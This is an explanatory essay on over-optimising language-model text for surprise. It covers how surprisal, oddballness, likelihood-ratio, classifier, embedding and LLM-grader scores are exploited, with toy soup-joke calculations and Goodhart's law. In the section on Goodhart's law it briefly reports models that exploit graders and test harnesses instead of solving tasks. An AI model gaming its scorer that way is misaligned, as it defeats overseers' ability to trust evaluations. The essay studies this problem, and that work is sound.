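# Over-optimising language-model text for surprise: how learned anomaly scores are exploited and how to tell

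## Anomaly scores and how text is optimised against them

An anomaly score is a number, computed by a trained model, that measures how unexpected or atypical a piece of text is. Surprise, novelty and originality scores are all anomaly scores. People use these scores to find mistakes in text and, more recently, to push language models (programs that write by predicting one word after another) towards fresher jokes, stories and research ideas. In the newer use, the score tends to keep rising after the text has stopped improving, and the text then gets worse.

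Suppose someone asks for an original joke about soup. The generator is the language model that writes the jokes. The scorer is the model or procedure that reads each joke and returns its anomaly score. The optimiser uses those scores either to choose among finished jokes or to change how the generator writes. The wanted property is what the person was asking for, presumably that the joke be both new and funny. Nobody knows how to write that property as a program, so the anomaly score is used in its place.

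Suppose the generator offers three candidates. The first is the old joke in which a diner finds a fly in his soup and the waiter tells him to keep his voice down, or everyone will want one. The second is "I asked for the soup of the day. They brought me Tuesday." The third is "Soup lighthouse the quarterly of, spoon verb eleven." No person would pick the third, but a score that measures only unexpectedness would very likely rank it first.

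### Probability and surprisal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) × p(x₂ | x₁, z) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}, z)

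Here z is the prompt and x is a text of T tokens. In *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025) note that a model built this way can score existing text as well as write new text. So any language model whose probabilities are accessible can serve as a scorer.

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of that probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a model gives "tomato" a probability of 0.2 after "They brought me", "Tuesday" 0.001 and "quarterly" 0.000001 (invented but plausible figures), the surprisals are 1.6, 6.9 and 13.8 nats. Because probabilities multiply, surprisals add. If the full stop after "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.7 nats, bringing the total for the two tokens to 7.6. Every extra token adds to the total, so length alone can raise it. Franceschelli and Musolesi therefore divide the total by the number of tokens.

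Nothing in this arithmetic knows about jokes. "Tuesday" scores well because it is unlikely, and "quarterly" scores twice as well for the same reason.

The model that scores the text can be separate from the one that generates it. Franceschelli and Musolesi score with a frozen model, whose weights don't change during training, while a second model learns to write. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) also measures each token's surprise under a separate model, but rewards the generator for low surprise rather than high. The score is the same whether the user chooses to treat surprise as a merit or a fault.

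### Detecting with a score and optimising it

An older use of anomaly scores is to flag possible problems for a human to check. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, built a score to find errors in writing. In "I was born in New … City", any word but "York" is suspicious. In "I was born in …, a small village", every possible name is improbable but none is odd, so their score compares a word's probability with the probabilities of the alternatives. Words that score above a threshold are flagged. On essays by learners of English, using the language model GPT2-XL, this method reached 40.5 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 38.9 for a threshold on plain probability. Detectors trained specifically for the task scored much higher, up to 73, but oddballness needs no training beyond choosing one threshold.

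The learners did not make their mistakes to raise the score, and none of them knew it existed. A moderately accurate score is useful under those conditions, and a false alarm takes only a moment to check.

Suppose a scorer gives extremely high marks to one worthless text in every thousand and is sound about the rest. It works very well as an alarm. But if a generator writes a thousand soup jokes and the optimiser keeps the top scorer, there is a 63% chance that the batch contains at least one of these worthless texts, and if it does, one of them will be chosen. The scorer's error rate is the same in both uses, but picking the highest score favours the texts it wrongly overrates. There is also no longer a person inspecting the high-scoring texts, because the optimiser accepts the top one automatically. Accuracy in detection is therefore fairly weak evidence of how a score will hold up as a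 target.

### Why anyone rewards surprise

Anyone who asks a chatbot for a joke will probably get an old one. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from the ChatGPT of early 2023, using ten different wordings of the request and starting a new conversation each time. Over 90% of the responses were the same 25 jokes, all of them already in circulation. Four of these, about a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book and some atoms, made up half of the 1,008.

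That model is now very old, but the sameness persists in newer ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, where 1 is a perfect match. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair.

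Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 had been compared only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is unsurprisingly close to zero. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Their count of what the answers said is more telling. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this figure is not typical.

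Tuning is usually blamed for the lack of variety in language-model text. In the standard recipe described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first train a model to follow requests, then train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then optimise the language model against those predictions. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that ordinary training already holds a model close to its training data and that tuning on human feedback narrows the range further. The loss is easy to miss because, as the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* points out, each tuned answer looks better by itself and the missing variety only shows across a large collection.

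Writers and humorists are the most obvious users who want less predictable text, but scientists want it too. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) cites several studies in which models' research ideas were less original than people's and stayed near familiar directions. It also explains that the usual remedy, rewarding good examples, does not suit this problem because rewarding a model for a successful original joke makes it more likely to repeat that joke, which is then no longer original.

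Rewarding improbable text addresses only half of what people want. Albalak and colleagues follow the common definition of creativity as originality together with effectiveness, which excludes both incoherent departures from the usual answers and polished clichés. They judge originality against the model's own past answers, because it is nearly impossible to check whether an idea is new in the whole history of human thought. An old joke can therefore pass their test if the model hasn't told it before.

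Changing the prompt is an alternative to rewarding surprise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably raised the measured variety of answers, with almost no downside. The reason to use an anomaly score is to get more than a better prompt can deliver.

### Three ways to apply the pressure

The simplest way to optimise text against an anomaly score is best-of-n sampling. The generator writes n soup jokes, the scorer rates them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The generator does not change, so it could have written any of these jokes without the scorer. A larger n is more likely to include its more unusual outputs.

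Text can also be optimised for surprise while it is being generated. At each step, the software alters the probabilities of the next token before drawing one, for instance by favouring continuations that the scorer rates as surprising. Cruder methods do not use a scorer. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance at every step but usually makes the text less coherent. Min-p discards tokens that are too improbable relative to the model's current confidence, which makes high temperatures more usable. When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p at a temperature of 2.0, 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, which they took as a reason to change training as well. Schaeffer and colleagues think it more likely that min-p does not increase variety in the first place, in which case the result provides little evidence about other kinds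 of steering.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator. It writes, the scorer marks, and training adjusts the generator's weights so that highly marked outputs become more probable. A popular version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the generator writes a group of G answers to one prompt and each answer competes with its siblings. If the scores are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

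A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four soup jokes score 2, 3, 3 and 8, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.35, so the advantages are −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71. Training then makes the tokens of the last joke more likely and those of the others less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go. Earlier methods needed an additional network to estimate the expected score, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

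In GRPO, only an output's score relative to the rest of its group matters. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which applies GRPO to problems with right and wrong answers, notes that when all or none of a group succeed, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the scores. Surprisal is a graded score and almost never ties. One of four jokes will therefore score highest even if all four are dull or all four are garbled, so the pressure towards strangeness does not stop by itself at any level. Designers can build in a stop. *ExTra* (2026), for example, gives its novelty bonus only to correct answers, which works for mathematics but is harder to arrange for tasks without clear right answers.

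### KL divergence and over-optimisation

Training of this kind starts from a frozen copy of the generator, the reference model, and it helps to know how far the generator has moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw texts from the current generator, take for each one the logarithm of its probability under the generator minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, and average:

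KL = average of [log p_generator(x) − log p_reference(x)]

The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model is zero if training has changed nothing. Suppose the reference model tells a fly joke 90% of the time and something else 10% of the time, and training reverses the proportions. Counting only those two outcomes, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats, whether the other text is brilliant or gibberish. Many training runs subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective to keep the generator close to the reference model. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained with and without this penalty.

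Best-of-n moves the distribution of outputs too, even though no weights change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its KL divergence from the original distribution as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and only 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each update starts from where the last one finished. In their experiments it used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement. They warn against using KL to compare the two methods, though it is a decent measure of how far a single method has moved the distribution.

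Over-optimisation means raising a score past the point where the wanted property stops improving and begins to fall. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller models on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and dropped. This happened with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised generator gets better at what the scorer measures, on new prompts as well as old ones.

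The small models in that experiment had learned from the judgements they stood in for, so there was some reason for the gold score to rise at first. Surprisal is not learned from such judgements. If optimising it improves the jokes for a while, it does so because the generator overused flies and rivers at the start, and how long the improvement lasts depends on what else is improbable.

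## How each kind of anomaly score works, and which text scores highest

The improbable texts an optimiser ends up with depend on how the scorer turns text into a number. People built most of these scores to catch errors, faulty records or intruders, so they had little reason to ask which text would score highest.

Suppose a language model has processed "The soup was too" and gives five possible next tokens the probabilities below. The figures are invented. The junk token is something like a stray fragment of web-page code, and only "political" has much chance of being a joke.

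| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Oddballness |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| salty | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| cold | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| political | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.83 |
| junk token | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.95 |

Both scores put the junk token first.

### Mean surprisal

Mean surprisal is surprisal per token:

S(x) = −(1/T) × [ln p(x₁ | z) + ln p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}, z)]

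Surprisal is a useful score for some purposes. Psychologists of language use it to measure how hard a word is to process. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) cites a large body of work in which surprisal from neural language models predicts how long people take to read. Engineers use surprisal to find odd records. *AnoLLM* (Tsai, Teng and colleagues, 2025) writes each row of a data table as text, adapts a language model to those rows, and uses each row's negative log-likelihood as its anomaly score. Tsai and colleagues report that this method performed best on six datasets that mix text with other kinds of data, and about as well as the top methods on 30 mostly numerical ones.

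The text that maximises this score is junk from start to finish. Surprisal also has no upper limit, so a rarer token always scores higher. For example, a token with a probability of one in a million scores 9.2 nats higher than the junk token in the table.

Less obviously, dividing by length favours constant strangeness over a single well-placed surprise. A joke often concentrates its surprise in one place. If 19 of its 20 tokens have a surprisal of 1 nat each and the punchline token has 7, the mean is 1.3. A text in which every token is slightly off, at 3 nats each, scores more than twice as high. Taking the maximum instead doesn't help much, because an ordinary sentence with one junk token then scores highest.

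Mi and colleagues found a related weakness of averages when they tried to predict, from the probabilities of the words in a sentence, whether a language model would misread an idiom or metaphor in it. On the hardest tests, average log-probability and oddballness often gave no usable signal for the larger models. A richer set of measures, which included peaks as well as averages, did substantially better. The study predicted the model's mistakes rather than the quality of the metaphors, but the result is relevant here because a user who wants fresh writing would hope to get sentences of this kind.

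### Oddballness

Oddballness, the score that Graliński and colleagues built to catch learners' errors, compares the probability p of the actual word with the probability P(v) of every word v in the vocabulary:

oddballness = Σ_v max(0, P(v) − p)

The oddballness of "cold" is 0.5, because the model gives "hot" a probability 0.35 higher and "salty" a probability 0.15 higher. If the model had instead given five words a probability of 0.2 each, each would have a surprisal of 1.61 nats and an oddballness of zero. By surprisal, all five would be stranger than "salty" in the table, even though no other word was more probable.

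Oddballness removes one easy way to get a high score, which is to use random digits. If a model gives every digit a probability of a tenth, each random digit has a surprisal of about 2.3 nats, so a list of telephone numbers has a fairly high mean surprisal. Its oddballness is zero, because a token adds to oddballness only when the model gave some other token a higher probability.

Oddballness also has a maximum of 1. Going from "political" to the junk token adds 0.12, and even rarer tokens add almost nothing. This weakens the incentive to look for them, but best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, and at any single position a less probable word never has lower oddballness. The five-way tie doesn't keep junk out either, because a sixth token with a probability of 0.001 beside those five words would score about 0.99. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there is almost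 always such a token.

### Why both extremes of probability are bad

The least probable text is junk, and Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the most probable text is awful too. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages by several methods. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Pure sampling draws at random from the model's full distribution. They reported perplexity, the exponential of mean surprisal, and counted how many passages got stuck repeating a phrase.

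| Source of the text | Perplexity | Mean surprisal (nats) | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.7% |
| People | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.4% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.2% |

Given a news item about stranded whales, beam search repeatedly restated the same 50 per cent increase, while pure sampling introduced seahorses, an airport and a migrating creature called the "umidauda". Human text falls between the two in how surprising it is, but much closer to pure sampling.

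Loops are so probable because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, as Holtzman and colleagues found. At the low-probability end, the trouble comes from the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are sampled fairly often. Once a bad token is sampled, it becomes part of the context for everything after it.

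Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people don't write the most probable text because speakers avoid stating the obvious. There is also a statistical reason, which *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it is extremely unlikely to occur. Each sequence that mixes heads and tails is even less probable, but there are so many of them that together they have nearly all the probability. Likewise, the most probable text under a language model can be one that hardly anybody would write. Meister and colleagues cite translation experiments in which the most probable translation was usually the empty string.

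Two sampling methods aim to keep text from being too predictable or too surprising. Nucleus sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. A method from Meister and colleagues favours tokens whose surprisal is close to the expected value at that position. In the soup example, the expected surprisal is 1.17 nats, so "salty" is the closest match. In Meister and colleagues' tests on summaries and stories, their method produced text of about the same quality as nucleus sampling, with less repetition.

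Both methods make text read more naturally, but someone who wants an original joke wants more than that. Nucleus sampling with a total probability of 0.95 keeps "hot", "salty" and "cold", and discards both "political" and the junk token. Probability alone can't be used to keep "political" while discarding the junk token.

Rewarding the generator for matching the human average surprise of about 2.5 nats per token wouldn't work, because text that alternates between predictable filler and junk can have exactly that average. When Holtzman and colleagues tuned some sampling methods to match human perplexity, the text lost coherence.

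McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, introduced a set of novelty tests called RAVEN. For each generated word, they found the shortest run of words ending there that appeared neither in the training data nor earlier in the text, and capped its length at five. They then averaged these lengths, so a lower average means more novel text. They tried twelve ways of choosing tokens on seven models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. Every change that raised novelty, such as a higher temperature or sampling from more of the low-probability tail, lowered quality. This result is sometimes taken to show that more novelty always means lower quality.

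However, with 336 combinations to assess, they used low perplexity under another model as a stand-in for quality instead of human readers, an assumption they called imperfect. This measure counts unfamiliar wording as poor almost by definition. Human text contained 1.4 to 3.3 times as many new two-word sequences as the models' text. With one setting of nucleus sampling, GPT-2 nearly matched human writing on both measures, with a perplexity of 93.7 against 89.4 and a novelty average of 4.41 against 4.47. The trade-off is best read as an effect of sampling settings on the models of 2021, since people evidently managed to be novel without it.

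### Density-based detectors

A density-based detector fits a probability model to normal examples and flags anything the model gives a low probability. For text, the score is surprisal. The method assumes that unfamiliar data get lower probabilities than familiar data, but this has proved false for images in some very simple cases.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They scored each image in bits per dimension, which is its surprisal in bits divided by its number of pixel values, and so corresponds to mean surprisal. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers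 were on average about 3,300 bits *less* surprising than new images of the kind the model was trained on. Similarly, a model trained on images of clothing gave an average of 2.96 to new clothing images and 1.83 to handwritten digits. Two other types of model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give lower scores to the photographs of animals and vehicles.

A run of 100 heads from the coin has a higher probability than any ordinary result, but it doesn't look like that coin's output. Similarly, a model of complicated images can give simple images a high probability even though they don't look like its training data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as particularly likely when the foreign data are simpler than the training data, and *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also finds it most pronounced in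 that case. But *Resultant* (2024) points out that simplicity doesn't explain the failure for pairs of datasets with similar complexity, and calls the fundamental reasons unresolved.

Several repairs followed, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the main ones. Some correct the likelihood for the complexity of the input. Another trains several models separately and subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average, so an input looks more anomalous when the models disagree. Typicality tests check whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value, so they flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Researchers were still working on the problem this year, as the title of *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) indicates. The problem seems to be rare in tabular data,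 judging by the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), which would fit with the good results of Tsai and colleagues.

A surprisal detector misses text that is abnormally probable. A passage that repeats one phrase over and over has lower surprisal than anything a person would write, so the detector rates it as exceptionally normal.

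A typicality test would catch that passage, but it is no better as an optimisation target. In the GPT-2 experiment, mean surprisal can fall at most about 2.5 nats below the human average, because it can't go below zero. Random tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 average at least 10.8 nats each, whichever model does the scoring. That is more than 8 nats above the human average, so noise still departs furthest from typical text.

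### Likelihood ratios

The most promising repair for text compares two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to recognise DNA from unfamiliar bacteria so that a classifier would not assign it to a known kind. They trained a model on sequences from known bacteria and found that its likelihoods barely separated familiar from unfamiliar DNA, scoring 0.626 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases in a sequence, which varies a lot among bacteria but does little to identify the species.

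They then trained a background model on copies of the same data in which they had randomly replaced some of the letters, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys meaningful patterns but leaves general statistics roughly intact. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_background(x)

The score cancels out whatever both models capture equally well. A low value indicates foreign data. Separation rose to 0.755, which is still not very reliable. Ren and colleagues suggest that text has a similar split between common function words and the words that carry the subject.

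Reversing the ratio's sign turns it into an anomaly score. Suppose the probabilities in the soup table come from a model of restaurant reviews, and a background model of general English gives "hot" 0.40, "salty" 0.29, "cold" 0.15, "political" 0.15 and the junk token 0.01. The scores, in the same order, are −0.22, −0.03, 0, 1.32 and 0. "Political" scores highest and the junk token falls level with "cold", an order that surprisal and oddballness cannot produce.

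This works only if the two models assign similar probabilities to junk. If the review model had given the junk token a probability of one in ten thousand, the token would score 4.6 and again rank highest. Models are least reliable at probabilities this small, and an optimiser will find the tokens on which their estimates differ. The choice of background model also matters. Ren and colleagues trained their background model on text with random substitutions, but not their main model, so with the sign reversed, text full of misprints would score very high.

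Even when the models agree on how unlikely junk text is, the highest scores go to text that is ordinary in general English but rare in restaurant reviews, not to good jokes. For example, a page of parliamentary proceedings should score well above any text about soup.

Other pairs of models give other scores. In *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) subtract one model's log-likelihood for a text from another's to measure how much more plausible the text is under one model than under the other. They also compare the same text in two different contexts, an approach also used in attempts to reward surprise and relevance together.

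### A classifier trained on normal and odd text

If someone has examples of the oddity in question, it is simpler to train a classifier on them. One of the methods Ren and colleagues tried for comparison was a classifier that separates real DNA from randomly altered copies. Its score is the log-odds:

C(x) = log [P(odd | x) / P(normal | x)]

When a classifier is trained on equal numbers of odd and normal examples, its log-odds that a text x is odd would ideally equal log p_odd(x) − log p_normal(x). The score is therefore another likelihood ratio, obtained without computing either likelihood, and what it measures depends on the examples. A classifier whose odd examples are scrambled sentences will learn to recognise scrambling, and may well rate a fresh, well-formed joke as normal.

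The text that scores highest on a trained classifier has more of whatever distinguished the odd training examples than any of those examples had. For example, a very simple classifier might add up a weight for each word. If "lighthouse" appeared mostly in odd examples and received a weight of 2, repeating it ten times would score 20. Surprisal would be harder to exploit this way, because repetition makes a word more probable, so the tenth "lighthouse" would add little to the score.

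Neural classifiers do more than add up words, but training constrains their output only on text that resembles the training examples. On text far from both classes, they can give almost any output with high confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which just rotating a handwritten digit made a network confidently classify it as a different digit. An optimiser that keeps the highest-scoring text will collect text that the classifier misclassifies in this way.

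### Distance from other texts

Surprisal responds to wording. "The broth was excessively hot" has a higher surprisal than "The soup was too hot" and contains no new idea. Embeddings, which represent meaning, offer a way around this. The score measures how far a text lies from some comparison texts:

surprise(x) = 1 − cos(e(x), c)

Here e(x) is the embedding of the text and c is the average embedding of the comparison texts. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

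In *QUIET*, Zou and Xu (2026) chose this measure for a test of creative writing because they thought surprisal depends too much on how rare the words are. They cut 36 blanks into an unpublished Chinese mystery story and had 12 commercial models fill them. The surprise of an answer was its distance from the average of all 12 answers to the same blank, divided by the largest such distance. Three language models also graded how well the answers met 20 written constraints, for instance that the narrator's job must follow from his brain abnormality.

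GLM-5.1-thinking scored highest for surprise (0.771). GPT-3.5-turbo, by far the oldest model in the test, came second (0.720), and Claude Opus 4.6 came eleventh (0.589). GPT-3.5-turbo was also the worst at meeting the constraints, scoring 0.538 against 0.757 for Claude Opus 4.6. Zou and Xu attribute its high surprise to its age. The other eleven models are recent, so the average is close to their answers and some way from the old model's. In a test with eleven old models and one new one, the new one would presumably have looked surprising. GPT-3.5-turbo still comes last on the overall QUIET score, which is constraint satisfaction × (1 + surprise).

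The published averages don't support Zou and Xu's claim that their results confirm the independence of surprise and constraint satisfaction. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two is about −0.5, or about −0.46 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Models whose answers lay further from the others tended to meet the constraints less well. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off, because 12 models are too few to exclude a true correlation of zero, but it is not evidence of statistical independence either. Zou and Xu are right, though, that neither ranking could replace the other.

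A bigger gap is that nobody rated the answers for originality. Before Zou and Xu designed the scoring, a collaborator gave the same story to 135 keen readers and writers. Of these, 100 gave up partway, 31 submitted unremarkable answers and four made a shortlist. Zou and Xu did not score those entries with the embedding measure, so it is unknown whether the shortlisted ones would have come out as surprising.

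Embedding distance is easy to maximise by changing the subject. Suppose the comparison texts are soup jokes. A joke in which the soup stands for parliament might have a cosine of 0.8 with their average and a surprise of 0.2, while a paragraph on drainage law has a cosine of 0.1 and a surprise of 0.9. Nonsense can also score high, because its embedding may be far from those of the jokes. Zou and Xu acknowledge that outlandish answers score high on surprise and rely on the constraints to remove them. Some other methods add new outputs to the comparison texts as the generator writes, which changes the score.

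### A language model as grader

The remaining option is to ask a language model how original a text is, say on a scale from 0 to 5. The user can take the grade as it comes or average the possible grades by their probabilities:

G(x) = Σ_k k × P(k | instructions, x)

If the grader gives a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, G is 3.4.

Developers train such models to follow instructions in general, which may not teach them to grade originality. Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025), in *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, tested language models on anomaly detection and found that they did markedly worse when the task was unsupervised. They suggest that the models' reasoning may not capture the concept of an anomaly. This is only indirect evidence about grading originality, because the task was to detect anomalies, not to grade jokes.

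The three models that graded QUIET checked written constraints, such as whether an object would fit in a coat pocket, which is easier than judging originality. Their agreement was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It stayed at 0.27 when Zou and Xu replaced the six-point grading scale with a three-point one, so they conclude that the models apply different standards. Graders will probably not agree much better about whether a story is original.

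One large advantage of a grader is that it would almost certainly score "The soup was too political" above the same sentence with a junk token at the end. But we can't tell from the formula which text it would score highest, because that depends on everything the grader learned in training. The only way to find out is to optimise against the grader and read the results, as in the joke-grading experiment described in a later section.

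A whole-number scale can limit over-optimisation, because GRPO stops pushing for higher scores once every output in a group gets a 5. Using a probability-weighted average of the grades removes this limit.

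## Why picking the highest score stops picking the best text

To see why a scorer that is right about almost every text can still lead an optimiser to the bad ones, split the score of a text into two parts:

score(x) = wanted property(x) + error(x)

When we score a soup joke by surprisal, we might want to measure how fresh and funny it is. The error is everything else that changes the score, such as a rare surname or a misprint. The error can also be negative, since a fresh joke in plain words scores lower than it should.

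The optimiser can use only the sum of a text's quality and the scoring error. A text can therefore get the highest score in a batch because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and larger batches tend to contain larger errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. Every bidder estimates what the item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins but has usually overestimated and so pays too much.

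Suppose that both parts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are independent, so that errors are no larger for bad texts than for good ones. Gao and colleagues show that any advantage in score then divides in proportion to the variances:

expected advantage in wanted property = advantage in score × Var(wanted property) / [Var(wanted property) + Var(error)]

If the error has three times the variance of the wanted property, a joke that scores 8 points above the mean is, on average, only 2 points better than the mean. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a better text on average, so ordinary noise can't explain why over-optimised text gets worse. Either the errors follow some other distribution, or they are larger for bad texts.

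### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

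Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse with ordinary noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Surprise scores have this problem because names, numbers and odd spellings raise the surprisal of good and bad jokes alike.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation selects text outside the range where the score and the wanted property are correlated. Among the jokes a chatbot usually tells, a less probable one may well be fresher, because the most probable ones are old. Outside that range, improbable text is mostly junk. This form of Goodhart's law does the most damage to surprise scores, and it comes with little warning because text in the ordinary range doesn't show where the correlation ends.

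Causal Goodhart occurs when a score correlates with the property we want, but raising the score doesn't improve that property. For example, a new idea usually leads a writer to unusual words, which raise surprisal. But replacing "hot" with "calefacient" in a joke about soup also raises surprisal, without adding a new idea. In a similar example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

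Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who games the score for their own ends, such as a contestant who knows that a program will rate stories for originality. Best-of-n selection exploits the scorer's errors even though the generator has no such aim. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to actively manipulate a scorer and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Lambert now describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. Adversarial Goodhart may also apply to surprise scores when a capable model can work out how its text is scored.

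### Inspired, broken or ordinary

Selection can go far wrong even when the scorer makes only one kind of mistake. Suppose that 98.9% of a generator's soup jokes are ordinary and worth 1 point, 0.1% are inspired and worth 4, and 1% are broken and worth 0. The scorer gives the ordinary and inspired jokes exactly what they are worth, which makes it right about 99% of the output, but it gives the broken ones 6.

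Best-of-n returns an inspired joke only if the batch contains at least one inspired joke and no broken ones. The chance that none of n jokes is broken is 0.99ⁿ. The chance that none is broken or inspired is 0.989ⁿ. Subtracting leaves the batches in which an inspired joke wins:

P(inspired) = 0.99ⁿ − 0.989ⁿ

| n | Inspired | Broken | Ordinary | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% | 1.05 |
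| 10 | 0.9% | 9.6% | 89.5% | 1.51 |
| 30 | 2.2% | 26.0% | 71.8% | 2.37 |
| 95 | 3.5% | 61.5% | 35.0% | 4.18 |
| 300 | 1.3% | 95.1% | 3.6% | 5.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 99.996% | 0.002% | 6.00 |

The chance of an inspired joke peaks at about 3.5% near n = 95 and is almost zero by n = 1,000. The mean score never falls, because adding a candidate to a batch cannot lower its highest score. Between n = 95 and n = 300, the mean score rises from 4.18 to 5.79, while the chance of an inspired joke drops by nearly two thirds.

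Even at the peak, n = 95, a broken joke is about 17 times as likely to win as an inspired one. The winner's average worth falls as soon as n increases, from 0.99 at n = 1 to 0.93 at n = 10 and 0.49 at n = 95. It would rise at first only if an inspired joke were worth more than about eleven ordinary ones. Someone who will read all the results and needs a single good line could reasonably value an inspired joke that highly, but picking the highest score is a poor method for someone who publishes whatever comes out.

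The example assumes that broken jokes are more common than inspired ones and also score higher. Their higher scores cause the eventual collapse in the chance of picking an inspired joke, while the frequencies determine how high that chance gets first. If broken jokes scored 3 instead of 6, they could never beat an inspired joke, and the chance would rise steadily, reaching 63% at n = 1,000. If they still scored 6 but the frequencies were swapped, with 1% inspired and 0.1% broken, the chance would peak at about 72% near n = 240 and then collapse.

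Junk outscores everything on surprisal, so the order of the scores is hardly in doubt. The frequencies are invented, and a current model at normal settings may well produce gibberish much less than one time in a hundred. But "broken" also covers jokes that wander off the subject or string together unrelated images, and those are probably more common than gibberish. Filtering out broken texts before selection would prevent the collapse to the extent that the filter catches them.

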